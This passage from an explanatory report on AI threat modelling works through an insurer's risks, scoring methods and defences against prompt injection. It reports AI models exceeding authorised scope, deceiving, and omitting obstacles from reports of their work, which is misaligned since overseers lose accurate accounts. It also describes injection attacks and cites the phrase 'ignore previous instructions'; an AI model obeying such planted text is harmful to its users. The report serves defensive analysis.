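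AIVSS is less useful for deciding what to fix first, because it pushes most flaws towards the top of the scale. OWASP works through ten examples, all with weak or no defences. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, so a team with these ten flaws would have seven tied for top priority.

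Fixed bands cause the same problem here as in a risk matrix. Scores of 6.9 and 7.0 fall in different bands, while 7.0 and 8.9 fall in the same one. OWASP warns against averaging scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. It also calls the lowest value of *M* provisional, to be adjusted as organisations report how well their defences work.

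Giving all ten characteristics equal weight can also produce strange results. In one example, an attacker gradually changes the goals of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The assistant has no relevant tools, and the CVSS score is only 2.1. AIVSS raises it to 7.1, largely because the assistant works in natural language, remembers earlier sessions, behaves unpredictably and is hard to inspect. These features make the manipulation easier to carry out and harder to notice, but the result is still an inaccurate answer. The insurer would want to know whether that answer could lead to a payment before rating the threat as high.

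Likelihood has little effect on the score. The flaw in the insurer's assistant would score 8.0 if criminals were already exploiting it and 7.0 if nobody had reported an exploit, and both scores are high. In this respect, AIVSS is more like Microsoft's impact-first rule than a calculation of expected loss. The project is also developing decision trees to help organisations decide how to respond to each severity band.

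A team that relied only on FRAME and AIVSS scores would miss wrongful refusals, the insurer's costliest threat. FRAME scores only attacks, and AIVSS starts from a vulnerability. When a model misjudges genuine photographs at the rate its developers expected, there is no attacker and, in the usual sense, no vulnerability.

### The insurer's list

The table applies the three methods to five of the insurer's threats. For the crash, suppose the model prices bent suspension as a scratch 20 times a year, and one in 1,000 of these mistakes leads to a serious accident. The matrix is the one above. The last column ranks the threats by the harm a single occurrence does.

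| Threat | Who loses | How often per year | Harm each time | Expected loss per year | Matrix score | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a valid claim | Claimants | 3,000 times | €900 | €2.7 million | 4 | 4 |
| Payment on an edited photograph | The insurer | 800 times | €600 | €480,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Theft of the claims archive | Customers | 2% chance | €8 million | €160,000 | 12 | 2 |
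| Takeover of the e-mail assistant | The insurer | 5% chance | €2 million | €100,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Crash after the model misses bent suspension | Road users | 2% chance | Death or severe injury | Not priced | Not scored | 1 |

The matrix gives its lowest scores to the two threats with the highest expected losses. A single refusal falls in the bottom severity band, and the top likelihood band covers both a 10% chance and 3,000 cases a year. If fraud increased tenfold, its score would still be 4. The team could treat a year's refusals as one event costing €2.7 million, which would score 16. The matrix has no rule for whether to count refusals singly or by the year, so two careful teams could get opposite results.

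Expected loss handles frequent threats better, but it would rank the crash near the bottom if the insurer put a price on a death. At €5 million for a death, a 2% annual chance would give an expected loss of only €100,000 a year, the same as the takeover of the assistant. The threshold suggested earlier avoids this problem, because the crash and the theft of the archive both exceed it and the insurer therefore has to plan for them whatever their expected loss.

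The insurer should test whether plausible changes to its guesses would alter the order of the three remaining threats. The chance of a takeover could be ten times lower or higher than 5%, which would put the expected loss anywhere from €10,000 to €1 million. At the upper end, takeover would rank above fraud but still below wrongful refusals.

Fraud could move to the top. Each edited photograph costs the insurer €240 on average, because 40% succeed at €600 each. Fraud therefore overtakes wrongful refusals at

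€2.7 million / €240 = 11,250 edited photographs a year

or about 5.6% of all claims. With 2,000 a year, fraud costs €480,000 and is clearly the smaller problem. With 20,000 it costs €4.8 million, and the order flips.

The ranking also depends on whose losses count. An insurer that considered only its own accounts would put fraud first in either case, because wrongful refusals appear there as savings.

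The insurer can use the random check of 1,000 paid claims suggested earlier to find out which fraud figure is closer to the truth. If 2,000 edited photographs arrive each year, 800 succeed, and the investigators should find about four in the sample. If 20,000 arrive, they should find about 40. Even if they recognise only half, the difference between two and 20 is large enough to show which threat costs more.

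## What risk remains after defences

For each threat on its list, the insurer can remove the feature that creates it, limit what an error can do, make the model harder to fool, detect errors and repair them, or accept the risk. It then has to estimate likelihood and severity again, because most defences change one and leave the other alone:

remaining loss per year = occurrences still expected × harm still expected each time

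The table shows one possible choice for each of the insurer's five threats. The effects are invented, like the other figures.

| Threat | Choice | Loss per year before | Loss per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a valid claim | Staff check every refusal before it goes out | 3,000 × €900 = €2.7 million | 600 × €900 = €540,000 |
| Payment on an edited photograph | Remove the payment preview | 800 × €600 = €480,000 | 600 × €600 = €360,000 |
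| Theft of the claims archive | Delete older files | 2% × €8 million = €160,000 | 2% × €6 million = €120,000 |
| Takeover of the e-mail assistant | Cap the assistant's payments at €20,000 a day | 5% × €2 million = €100,000 | 5% × €40,000 = €2,000 |
| Crash after the model misses bent suspension | A mechanic looks at all damage near a wheel | 2% chance | 0.4% chance |

The first row assumes that staff correct 80% of the 4,000 wrongful refusals, and that a quarter of the other 800 claimants win an appeal. The appeal rate may be optimistic, because the mistakes staff miss are probably the hard cases. If the system refuses 10,000 claims a year and each check costs €15, the insurer also pays €150,000 a year for checking.

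The cap on the assistant's payments reduces the loss and also makes the insurer's least reliable guess, the 5% chance of a takeover, matter very little. Even a 50% chance would mean an expected loss of only €20,000 a year. However, the cap limits each day's loss, so an attacker who went unnoticed for a month could still take €600,000.

Teams often overestimate what several defences achieve together. Two checks that each stop half of all edited photographs will together stop three-quarters if they fail independently, but only half if they both miss the same ones.

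Accepting a risk is reasonable when the next defence would cost more than it saves. The insurer should record who accepted the risk, the estimated loss, and what would make it reconsider. The mechanic's check makes a crash less likely but no less severe, so someone still has to decide whether to accept a 0.4% annual chance of a death or keep the system from pricing such damage at all.

### When a hardened model is worth using

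Developers can make an image model harder to fool by training it on attacked images, but it then usually makes more mistakes on ordinary ones. Samsinger and colleagues, whose formula gave the fraudster's payoff, also worked out when a defender should accept this exchange. They score a model by a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (1 − *ρ*) × *acc* + *ρ* × *rob*

Here *ρ* is the share of inputs that attackers have altered, *acc* is the model's accuracy on clean inputs and *rob* is its accuracy on attacked ones. Let Δ*acc* be the accuracy that hardening costs on clean inputs, and Δ*rob* the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. The hardened model scores higher only if

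*ρ* > Δ*acc* / (Δ*acc* + Δ*rob*)

Samsinger and colleagues applied this to published results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. Hardening reduced one model's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The hardened version was worth using only if attackers altered more than about 17% of the images. For a second group of models, the threshold was about 10%. The version its developers preferred was the best choice only if attackers altered more than about 30% of the images.

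Edited photographs make up 1% of the insurer's claims. The 17% threshold implies that hardening raised the first model's accuracy on attacked pictures by about 39 percentage points. If only 1% of inputs are attacks, that gain would offset a loss of about 0.4 points on clean inputs, but the model lost 7.9 points.

These models date from 2018 and 2019, and the calculation assumes that every error costs the same. If an error on an attacked input costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes

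Δ*acc* / (Δ*acc* + *k* × Δ*rob*)

With *k* = 10, the 17% threshold falls to about 2%. A company whose malware scanner misses one file could lose its whole network, so *k* might be in the hundreds and hardening could be worthwhile even if attacks were very rare. For the insurer, a successful edit costs €600, less than the €900 a wrongful refusal costs a claimant, so the threshold would rise to about 23% if all its ordinary errors were wrongful refusals.

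Newer hardened models still lose accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. Among pairs with exactly the same architecture, the hardened models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark and the type of attack. The table compares the most robust model on each of three benchmarks with the best ordinary model, using Samsinger and colleagues' formula and assuming that the ordinary model classifies every attacked image incorrectly.

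| Benchmark | Best ordinary model, clean images | Most robust model, clean images | Most robust model, attacked images | Share of attacks above which hardening pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16% |

The threshold on CIFAR-10 is lower for newer models than for older ones, but the other two benchmarks are harder and closer to real photographs. None of the hardened models is newer than 2024, so a developer should measure the loss on a current model with their own data. Bunzel refuses to combine the two accuracies into one score because any average hides information. A team choosing between two models still has to weigh the two accuracies, and using the formula at least requires it to state the weights.

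For the insurer, the type of attack matters more than the threshold. These models resist tiny changes spread over an image's pixels. A dent drawn with a photo editor is a large change in one place, and the accuracy figures for attacked images do not measure how well the models handle it.

### Making the attack unprofitable

The insurer can also leave the model alone and change what the fraudster earns. In the earlier example, he gained €115 per attempt on average, with a penalty of €200 for each failure. If the penalty rises to €1,000, his average result is

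−5 − (1,000 × 0.6) + (600 × 0.4) = −€365

He now needs to succeed 63% of the time to break even, instead of 26%.

The average penalty of €200 assumes that one failed claim in ten leads to an investigation that costs the fraudster €2,000. The insurer could raise the average to €1,000 by investigating half of all failed claims, but it does not know which of them are fraudulent. Suppose its 10,000 refusals include 1,200 edited photographs and 4,000 valid claims. If it investigated half of the refusals at random, it would catch 600 fraudsters but also investigate 2,000 honest customers. If staff had already corrected 80% of the wrongful refusals, that second number would fall to 400. The insurer should therefore correct wrongful refusals before it raises the penalty.

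Samsinger and colleagues also list raising an attacker's running costs and reducing his reward as ways to discourage him. Requiring a short video filmed in the app might raise the cost of an attempt from €5 to €50, leaving him a gain of €70. Paying the repair shop instead of the claimant would deter him more. The owner of an undamaged car has no use for a free repair unless the shop shares the money with him, and if he received €100 instead of €600, he would lose €85 per attempt.

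Organised groups also have fixed costs. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model regularly, for example every quarter, so that attacks prepared against the old version stop working. The ring that spent €20,000 copying the insurer's model would have made a profit of €95,000 from 1,000 attempts in a year. If it had to rebuild the copy every quarter, its profit would fall to €35,000. Retraining may achieve less if the new model makes many of the same mistakes as the old one.

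The remaining risk is hard to estimate because a higher penalty reduces losses only by deterring attempts, not by making edits less likely to succeed. If half of the 2,000 attempts stopped and the success rate stayed the same, the annual loss would fall from €480,000 to €240,000. But the success rate would probably rise, because the people who stop are likely to be the least skilled. A ring that succeeds 70% of the time would still make an average of €115 per attempt with the higher penalty. Some people who stop editing photographs may turn to stolen accounts instead, so the insurer also has to re-estimate that threat.

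### Limits outside the model

Filters and training reduce the number of successful prompt injections but do not eliminate them. David C warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection, and recommends using safeguards in ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. The payment cap is one such safeguard, and it works just as well against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

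Human approval is less dependable. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that some attacks are hard to notice. An injected instruction can make an e-mail assistant hide private data in a reply as invisible characters. A hijacked coding agent that needs permission to download software can instead add a reference to a malicious package, which the programmer may then install when the program fails to run.

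Before relying on employees to approve payments, the insurer should count how many requests each would have to review. Suppose an employee stops 90% of false requests when reviewing 20 a day, but only half when reviewing 500. If the 500 are all the payment requests and the 20 are those that go to a new bank account or exceed the repair estimate, reviewing all of them would let through five times as many false requests, provided that the false ones are all among the 20.

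David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a language model should drop to a party's privileges when it reads that party's text. A claimant can add documents to his own file and ask about its progress. He cannot approve a payment or open another customer's file, so the assistant should not be able to do either while it is reading his e-mail. If it also reads a repair shop's invoice in the same task, then by the same logic it keeps only the privileges that the claimant and the shop share.

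This is stricter than the usual advice to give an agent no more access than its user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that following that advice stops a malicious user of a booking assistant from reading other people's calendars. But a hotel's description could still contain an instruction to book the most expensive suite, and the assistant could obey it because the user is allowed to book one.

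The rule limits the harm from a takeover to the misuse of one file, but it also stops the assistant from requesting payments, which was part of its purpose. To restore that function, the insurer has to separate reading the e-mail from acting on it.

### Design patterns for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to design agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

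| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through outside data, which the model does not see | Requests that the developers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the contents of a planned message | Changing course because of what it reads |
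| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Tasks that do not split into short, separate answers |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text; a model with tools handles the result without seeing it | Falsify the result | Learning from explanations and examples in outside text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside text | Change the data that passes through the program | Steps that the program did not provide for |
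| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Distort the query that the model drew from the request | Answers that reflect everything the user wrote |

How much these restrictions reduce a system's usefulness depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an assistant that handles e-mail and calendars to lose little by following a fixed plan, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. A coding agent loses more if it can see only a formal description of outside software and none of the examples. The researchers based these judgements on an analysis of ten cases and did not measure the loss.

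Researchers have measured the remaining risk for CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich that follows the code-then-execute pattern. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one model in CaMeL plans from the user's request, while another, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted data. An ordinary program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call. The paper reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in a standard test and completed about as many tasks as a system without this defence.

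Later tests found that CaMeL had larger drawbacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), it was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of five models. In *AgentSys* (2026), it stopped every attack and completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, although that test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL and a similar defence made an agent ten to a hundred times slower.

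*CapLite* (2026) compares several defences on 15 models. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, and the paper's own method let through none. With either defence, the models completed about 29% of tasks under attack. With each of three less strict defences, they completed 35% to 41%, but 214 to 676 attacks got through. Like *AgentSys* and *AttriGuard*, the paper proposes a rival to CaMeL, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

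Part of the loss comes from how developers set the system up. CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL performed reasonably only after researchers had added these formats to the tool descriptions, which they consider a modest, one-time job. Another part is harder to avoid because, according to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defences cannot support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has just read.

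A pattern also protects an agent only as well as its rules fit the agent's tools. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of CaMeL and of Progent, another system that restricts an agent's privileges, and found no clear drop in successful attacks for either. Progent also cut performance on ordinary tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations, which controlled agents through a command line. Still, a team that copies a design may not get its published success rate.

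Even a correct implementation leaves some risk. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that its rules blocked every attack, but usefulness collapsed. With the rules switched off, many attacks succeeded. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so the separation between planning and reading no longer protected it. In CaMeL's original tests, one of the two successful injections also relied on a document, which contained instructions for a payment. The paper treats such remaining cases as a general limit of this kind of defence.

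The insurer would face this problem whenever its assistant paid an invoice. It could use one model to extract the invoice number and amount. An ordinary program could then compare them with the approved repair estimate and pay only an account already on file. The sender of a false invoice could then gain no more than the estimate allows. But if an edited photograph had made the estimate wrong, the program would still pay the wrong amount.

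### Learning from attacks that happen

The insurer cannot build every defence in advance, and some would protect it against frauds that nobody commits. It could instead use the method of Barth and colleagues, which moves the defender's budget towards the routes that attackers use. For example, a software company that plans ahead would divide its effort equally among five equally severe flaws, while a reactive company would put more effort into the one that criminals are exploiting. Barth and colleagues advise giving older attacks exponentially less weight than recent ones.

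Reacting also means being able to undo damage. Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, so that the team can detect any later change to either. An attacker can then corrupt only new examples, and the team can return to an earlier version of the data. At the insurer, this would catch an employee who altered old labels, but not a claimant whose false claim entered the training data with a valid signature.

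The case for reacting depends on having many attacks to learn from. Barth and colleagues prove a limit on how much more an attacker can earn per attack, on average, against a reactive defence than against the best fixed one. Suppose there are ten routes into a system, and each unit spent defending a route adds one unit to the attacker's cost of using it. The limit is about 14% of the defence budget after 100 attacks and 4% after 800. After a single attack it is more than four times the budget, so it guarantees nothing.

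Photograph fraud suits this method because it produces about 800 false payments a year, as long as the insurer's random checks reveal enough of them. The method fails when the first loss is unbearable, because the defender gets no chance to use what it has learned. It also leaves the defender spending nothing on a route until somebody has attacked it. At a 2% chance a year, the insurer would wait 50 years on average for the first theft of its claims archive, and that theft would expose every customer whose file it still held. The insurer has to pay to protect the archive now, without any attack to learn from, and it has to pay for the mechanic who looks for bent suspension on the same terms.

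## Deciding not to build or release a system

After the insurer has chosen its defences, some threats may still carry more risk than the people exposed to them could bear. These people often do not profit from the system, and a large enough loss can ruin them permanently. If the developer cannot reduce the remaining risk to a level they could bear, it should not deploy the system, even if the average benefit exceeds the average harm.

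This rule is stricter than adding up expected gains and losses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that letting the model price damage near a wheel would save the insurer €200,000 a year in mechanics' fees but bring back the 2% annual chance of a serious crash. The expected loss, as estimated earlier, is €100,000 a year, so the expected saving is larger. But a driver who died would have received almost none of that saving, and no later payment could compensate him.

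People accept a small chance of death whenever they get into a car, so the mere possibility of an unbearable loss is not enough reason to reject a system. Anyone who argues against building or releasing a system because of such a loss has to say what probability of it would be acceptable, and reasonable people will choose different limits. The argument is most persuasive when the developer has no good evidence that the loss is rare, as is usually the case with deliberate attacks.

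### Three versions of the advice

Google, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Microsoft have all published advice on when not to build or release a system, but they recommend different next steps. In its white paper on AI governance, Google writes that if a danger is severe enough and nobody has a reliable way to combat it, the right decision may be to delay releasing the application until better protection exists.

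Waiting for a protection makes less sense if it may never arrive. David C, writing for the NCSC in December 2025, thinks this is likely for prompt injection, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). The developer can still do the job with ordinary software or people.

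In February 2026 Microsoft applied the idea to single features, writing that if a team cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people affected, that is "a signal to rethink the feature, not to accept the risk by default". One common way to accept a risk by default is to launch on the planned date before anyone has decided what to do about it.

The insurer could follow all three publications by waiting for a better detector of edited photographs before paying claims without review, collecting bank details through a form instead of having a language model read them from an e-mail, and removing the payment preview from the app. None of them gives a threshold for unacceptable harm or specifies who should decide. Their wording is also tentative ("may", "a signal"), which leaves a manager who wants to launch plenty of room to disagree.

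A developer can abandon a system at several points, including the three named in the title of *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, a conference session organised by Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020). Stopping at the design stage costs least, but the developer then knows least about how the system would behave. By the time it has test results, it has also spent the money and promised the product to someone, which creates pressure to continue. The developer can reduce that pressure by writing down, before work starts, which results would make it stop.

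### Five questions

The insurer can apply the advice to a design by asking what the worst credible loss is, whether anyone could undo it, whether a reliable defence exists, who would bear the loss, and what would happen without the system.

A loss is credible if the team can describe every step that leads to it without relying on extraordinary luck. This excludes a meteorite hitting the data centre but includes the theft of the claims archive. For an agent that reads text written by strangers, the team should assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can reach.

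Whether a loss can be undone often depends on the design. Microsoft recommends human approval for irreversible actions, and a delay can also help. If an insurer holds each payment for two days before sending it, staff have time to cancel a false one, though honest claimants wait two days longer for their money.

A reliable defence has to work even when the model misbehaves and the attacker knows about the defence. A filter that blocks known phrases doesn't meet this standard because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Google describes a stronger arrangement in its data centres, where an AI system controls the cooling. A second layer verifies the system's actions before they take effect, ordinary rules serve as a backup, and the controls switch to a neutral state if the AI violates a safety limit. People can also override it at any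 time. The cooling system could do expensive damage, but its engineers know what a safe state looks like and can return to it without the model's help, which isn't possible once an address has leaked.

The team then identifies who would bear the loss and whether they agreed to the risk. Google holds that delegating a decision to a machine can be acceptable even when the stakes are high, provided people have a meaningful choice about it and can revise the decision. A customer who chooses instant settlement over a human assessor has such a choice, but the driver of the oncoming car does not.

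Finally, the team compares the design with what would actually happen without it. People may keep doing the job, with their own mistakes and delays, or a narrower system may provide most of the benefit.

The insurer should not add up scores for the answers, because a good answer to one question could then offset a disqualifying answer to another. A design fails if its worst credible loss is more than the people who bear it can withstand, nobody can undo that loss, and no reliable defence exists. Comparing the situation with and without the system can justify an exception, for example when a medical device is the only treatment for a fatal disease, or show that an exception is unnecessary.

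### An agent that can pay out €5 million

So far the insurer's planned e-mail assistant has handled only small payments. Suppose a manager proposes a larger version that reads claimants' mail, settles claims for injuries as well as dents, and can draw on an account containing €5 million. This version would save €1 million a year in staff time.

Suppose also that a malicious e-mail has a 1% chance of taking control of the agent, and that an attacker sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 63%, as calculated earlier. One success is enough to empty the account, so the attacker can expect to take

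(1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) × €5 million ≈ €3.2 million

One such attacker every three years would cancel out the whole saving.

In a second design, an ordinary program outside the model refuses any payment above €2,000 and allows only one payment per e-mail. The attacker can now expect one success in 100 attempts, worth

100 × 0.01 × €2,000 = €2,000

The limit of one payment per e-mail is essential because, without it, a single successful attack could still empty the account by triggering 2,500 payments of €2,000.

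The cap would send injury claims back to staff, so the agent would save less. If the saving fell to €400,000 a year, it would still take 200 attackers a year, each sending 100 e-mails, to cancel it out. The cap also makes the attack less attractive, because it cuts the average value of each e-mail to the attacker from about €32,000 to €20.

The estimate for the first design depends heavily on assuming that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that an attacker has a one in ten chance of knowing a trick that fools this agent, and that the trick works on 10% of attempts. The average chance of success per attempt is still 1%, but nine attackers in ten will now fail however often they try, so the expected take falls to about €500,000. If one attacker tries each year, that is half the saving rather than more than three times it. The insurer has no good way to tell which assumption is closer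 to the truth. The capped design's figure is €2,000 under both assumptions, because the average number of successes does not depend on whether attempts are independent.

A better model would not remove the risk either. If the success rate per attempt fell to 0.1%, 100 independent attempts would still earn an attacker about €480,000 on average, and sending 1,000 e-mails would again give a 63% chance of emptying the account.

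| Question | Agent with a €5 million account | Agent capped at €2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst credible loss? | €5 million, and every file the agent can open | €2,000 per successful e-mail, and the sender's own file |
| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely, once the money has moved on | Rarely, but the insurer can absorb it |
| Does a reliable defence exist? | No | Yes, against large payments; no, against small false ones |
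| Who bears the loss? | The insurer, and injured claimants who have to wait for money | The insurer |
| What happens without the system? | Staff settle the claims, at an extra cost of €1 million a year | Staff settle the small claims, at an extra cost of €400,000 a year |

The first design fails because injured people could miss payments they need for treatment while the insurer refilled the account. The insurer itself would probably survive the loss, since €5 million is a tenth of the reserves assumed earlier. If it kept a separate fund for injured people, it might reasonably call the loss bearable, but the design would still be a poor bargain because the insurer would be risking five years' savings on a defence that nobody can show to be reliable.

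The second design may pass, but the figures in the table assume that the agent can open only the sender's file, and the insurer still has to check how often the agent would wrongly refuse honest claimants. The cap alone also does not satisfy the stricter rule, described earlier, that a model should have only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it reads.

### What companies have withheld

Several large AI companies have decided not to build or release a system and have published at least some of their reasons. Google writes in its white paper that it had "so far" chosen not to offer a general API for facial recognition, which would have let customers' own programs use Google's service to identify faces for whatever purpose they chose. Google cites unanswered questions about technology and policy, and the concern that customers could use the service for extreme surveillance.

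Google released its Android operating system and its machine learning library TensorFlow for anyone to use because it judged that the benefits largely outweighed misuse by a small fraction of bad actors. Facial recognition differs on two of the five questions. The person identified bears the loss and has usually not consented, and Google cannot reliably stop a customer from pointing the software at a crowd. The white paper also describes intervening before release, by restricting the models Google's researchers develop or the type of research they pursue.

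OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

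PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it does what people want and showed "higher levels of deception". The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a high standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the attack on Hugging Face, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

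The decision delayed OpenAI's next Astra release but did not end the line. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the decision. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, which, like the insurer's payment cap, is a limit outside the model.

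It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 met the bar that GPT-6.1 had missed. In its safety report, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). One of OpenAI's two stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 concerned the same sort of behaviour. GPT-6.2 may still report its work more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1. But outsiders cannot check how close either model came to a bar that OpenAI set for itself.

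OpenAI has also released models with some of their abilities restricted. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The company tightened the default limits for GPT-6.2. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the restrictions block some legitimate research and make the new model less useful than the old one even for permitted security tasks. Some honest users are therefore worse off, as the insurer's customers are when a stricter photograph check turns them away.

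### Browsing agents, released with a known weakness

Companies have released agents that browse the web despite known security risks. When OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection as an unsolved problem. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic reported that a persistent attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against its newest model. It called this a meaningful risk and said no browser agent was immune, but made its own available to more customers. Companies have since given these agents more tasks. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a user's calendar.

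These releases are easier to justify than the insurer's €5 million agent, although both depend on a model that an attacker can fool. Here the user chooses whether to switch the agent on and what to let it do. Atlas, for example, offered a mode in which the agent worked without access to the user's logged-in accounts. The worst credible loss depends mostly on the user's choices. If he asks a logged-out agent to compare prices, an attacker can do little more than mislead him about the prices. If he lets the agent use his bank and e-mail accounts, he could lose his savings.

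But many users cannot easily judge that difference, and their consent does not cover everyone affected. An inbox contains other people's letters, addresses and medical news, and none of those people agreed to let an agent read them. A company that calls the problem unsolved has at least warned its customers, but it has also admitted that it has no reliable defence, so its case for release has to rest on limiting the damage.

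The lack of known criminal cases counts in the companies' favour, but only weakly, and the agents are gaining more access each year.

### Where the law has already decided

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025, so developers cannot choose to build or release systems for them there. It prohibits systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans predicting that people will commit a crime solely from their profile, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Other bans cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions,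 and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026. It adds bans, effective 2 December 2026, on using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

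Most of the bans depend on what a system is for, so better defences would not make a banned system legal. The insurer could not assess its call-centre staff's work with a program that judges their moods from their voices, however accurate and secure the program was. Threat modellers should therefore check the list of prohibited uses before estimating likelihood and severity.

The Act classes another group of uses as high-risk but lawful. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then to control any they cannot eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". A provider that cannot honestly make that judgement may not put the system on the market, so the article contains a legal version of the no-build argument. It does not define "acceptable"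 or set a numerical threshold, and for many systems the provider makes the judgement itself.

This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The listed insurance uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. They do not include judging car damage, so the duty would probably not apply to the insurer even after 2027, and the insurer would have to adopt the test voluntarily.

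### The benefits people would lose

Refusing to build a system also does harm, and the people harmed are hard to see. If an insurer rejects an agent that could have sent a payment in a day, nobody investigates when the payment arrives three weeks late. Google argues that safety benchmarks should include the opportunity cost of not using an available AI system. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports a similar concern about a security rule that David C passed on from social media. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

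The history of SQL injection strengthens the objection. David C writes that these attacks on databases peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had dealt with the risk. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Defaults improved after a decade of break-ins, and the attack is now rare. If every company had refused to connect a website to a database until the problem was solved, customers would have lost years of online shopping and banking, and engineers might have taken longer to learn how to build safer sites.

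But website owners in 2010 already had a remedy in parameterised queries and were slow to apply it. David C draws the opposite lesson from the same history, warning that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers put language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection. Learning from break-ins also serves the company better than it serves the customers whose data have already leaked.

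Deciding whether to build or release a system still requires weighing the benefits lost without it. These losses are often smaller than they first appear, because the realistic alternative is a narrower design. The insurer's capped agent, for example, keeps €400,000 of the €1 million saving and pays small claims just as quickly. The objection is strongest when no narrower design would work and people would die because of the delay, as they might if a hospital withheld a good diagnostic model for a year.

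### Human error as the baseline

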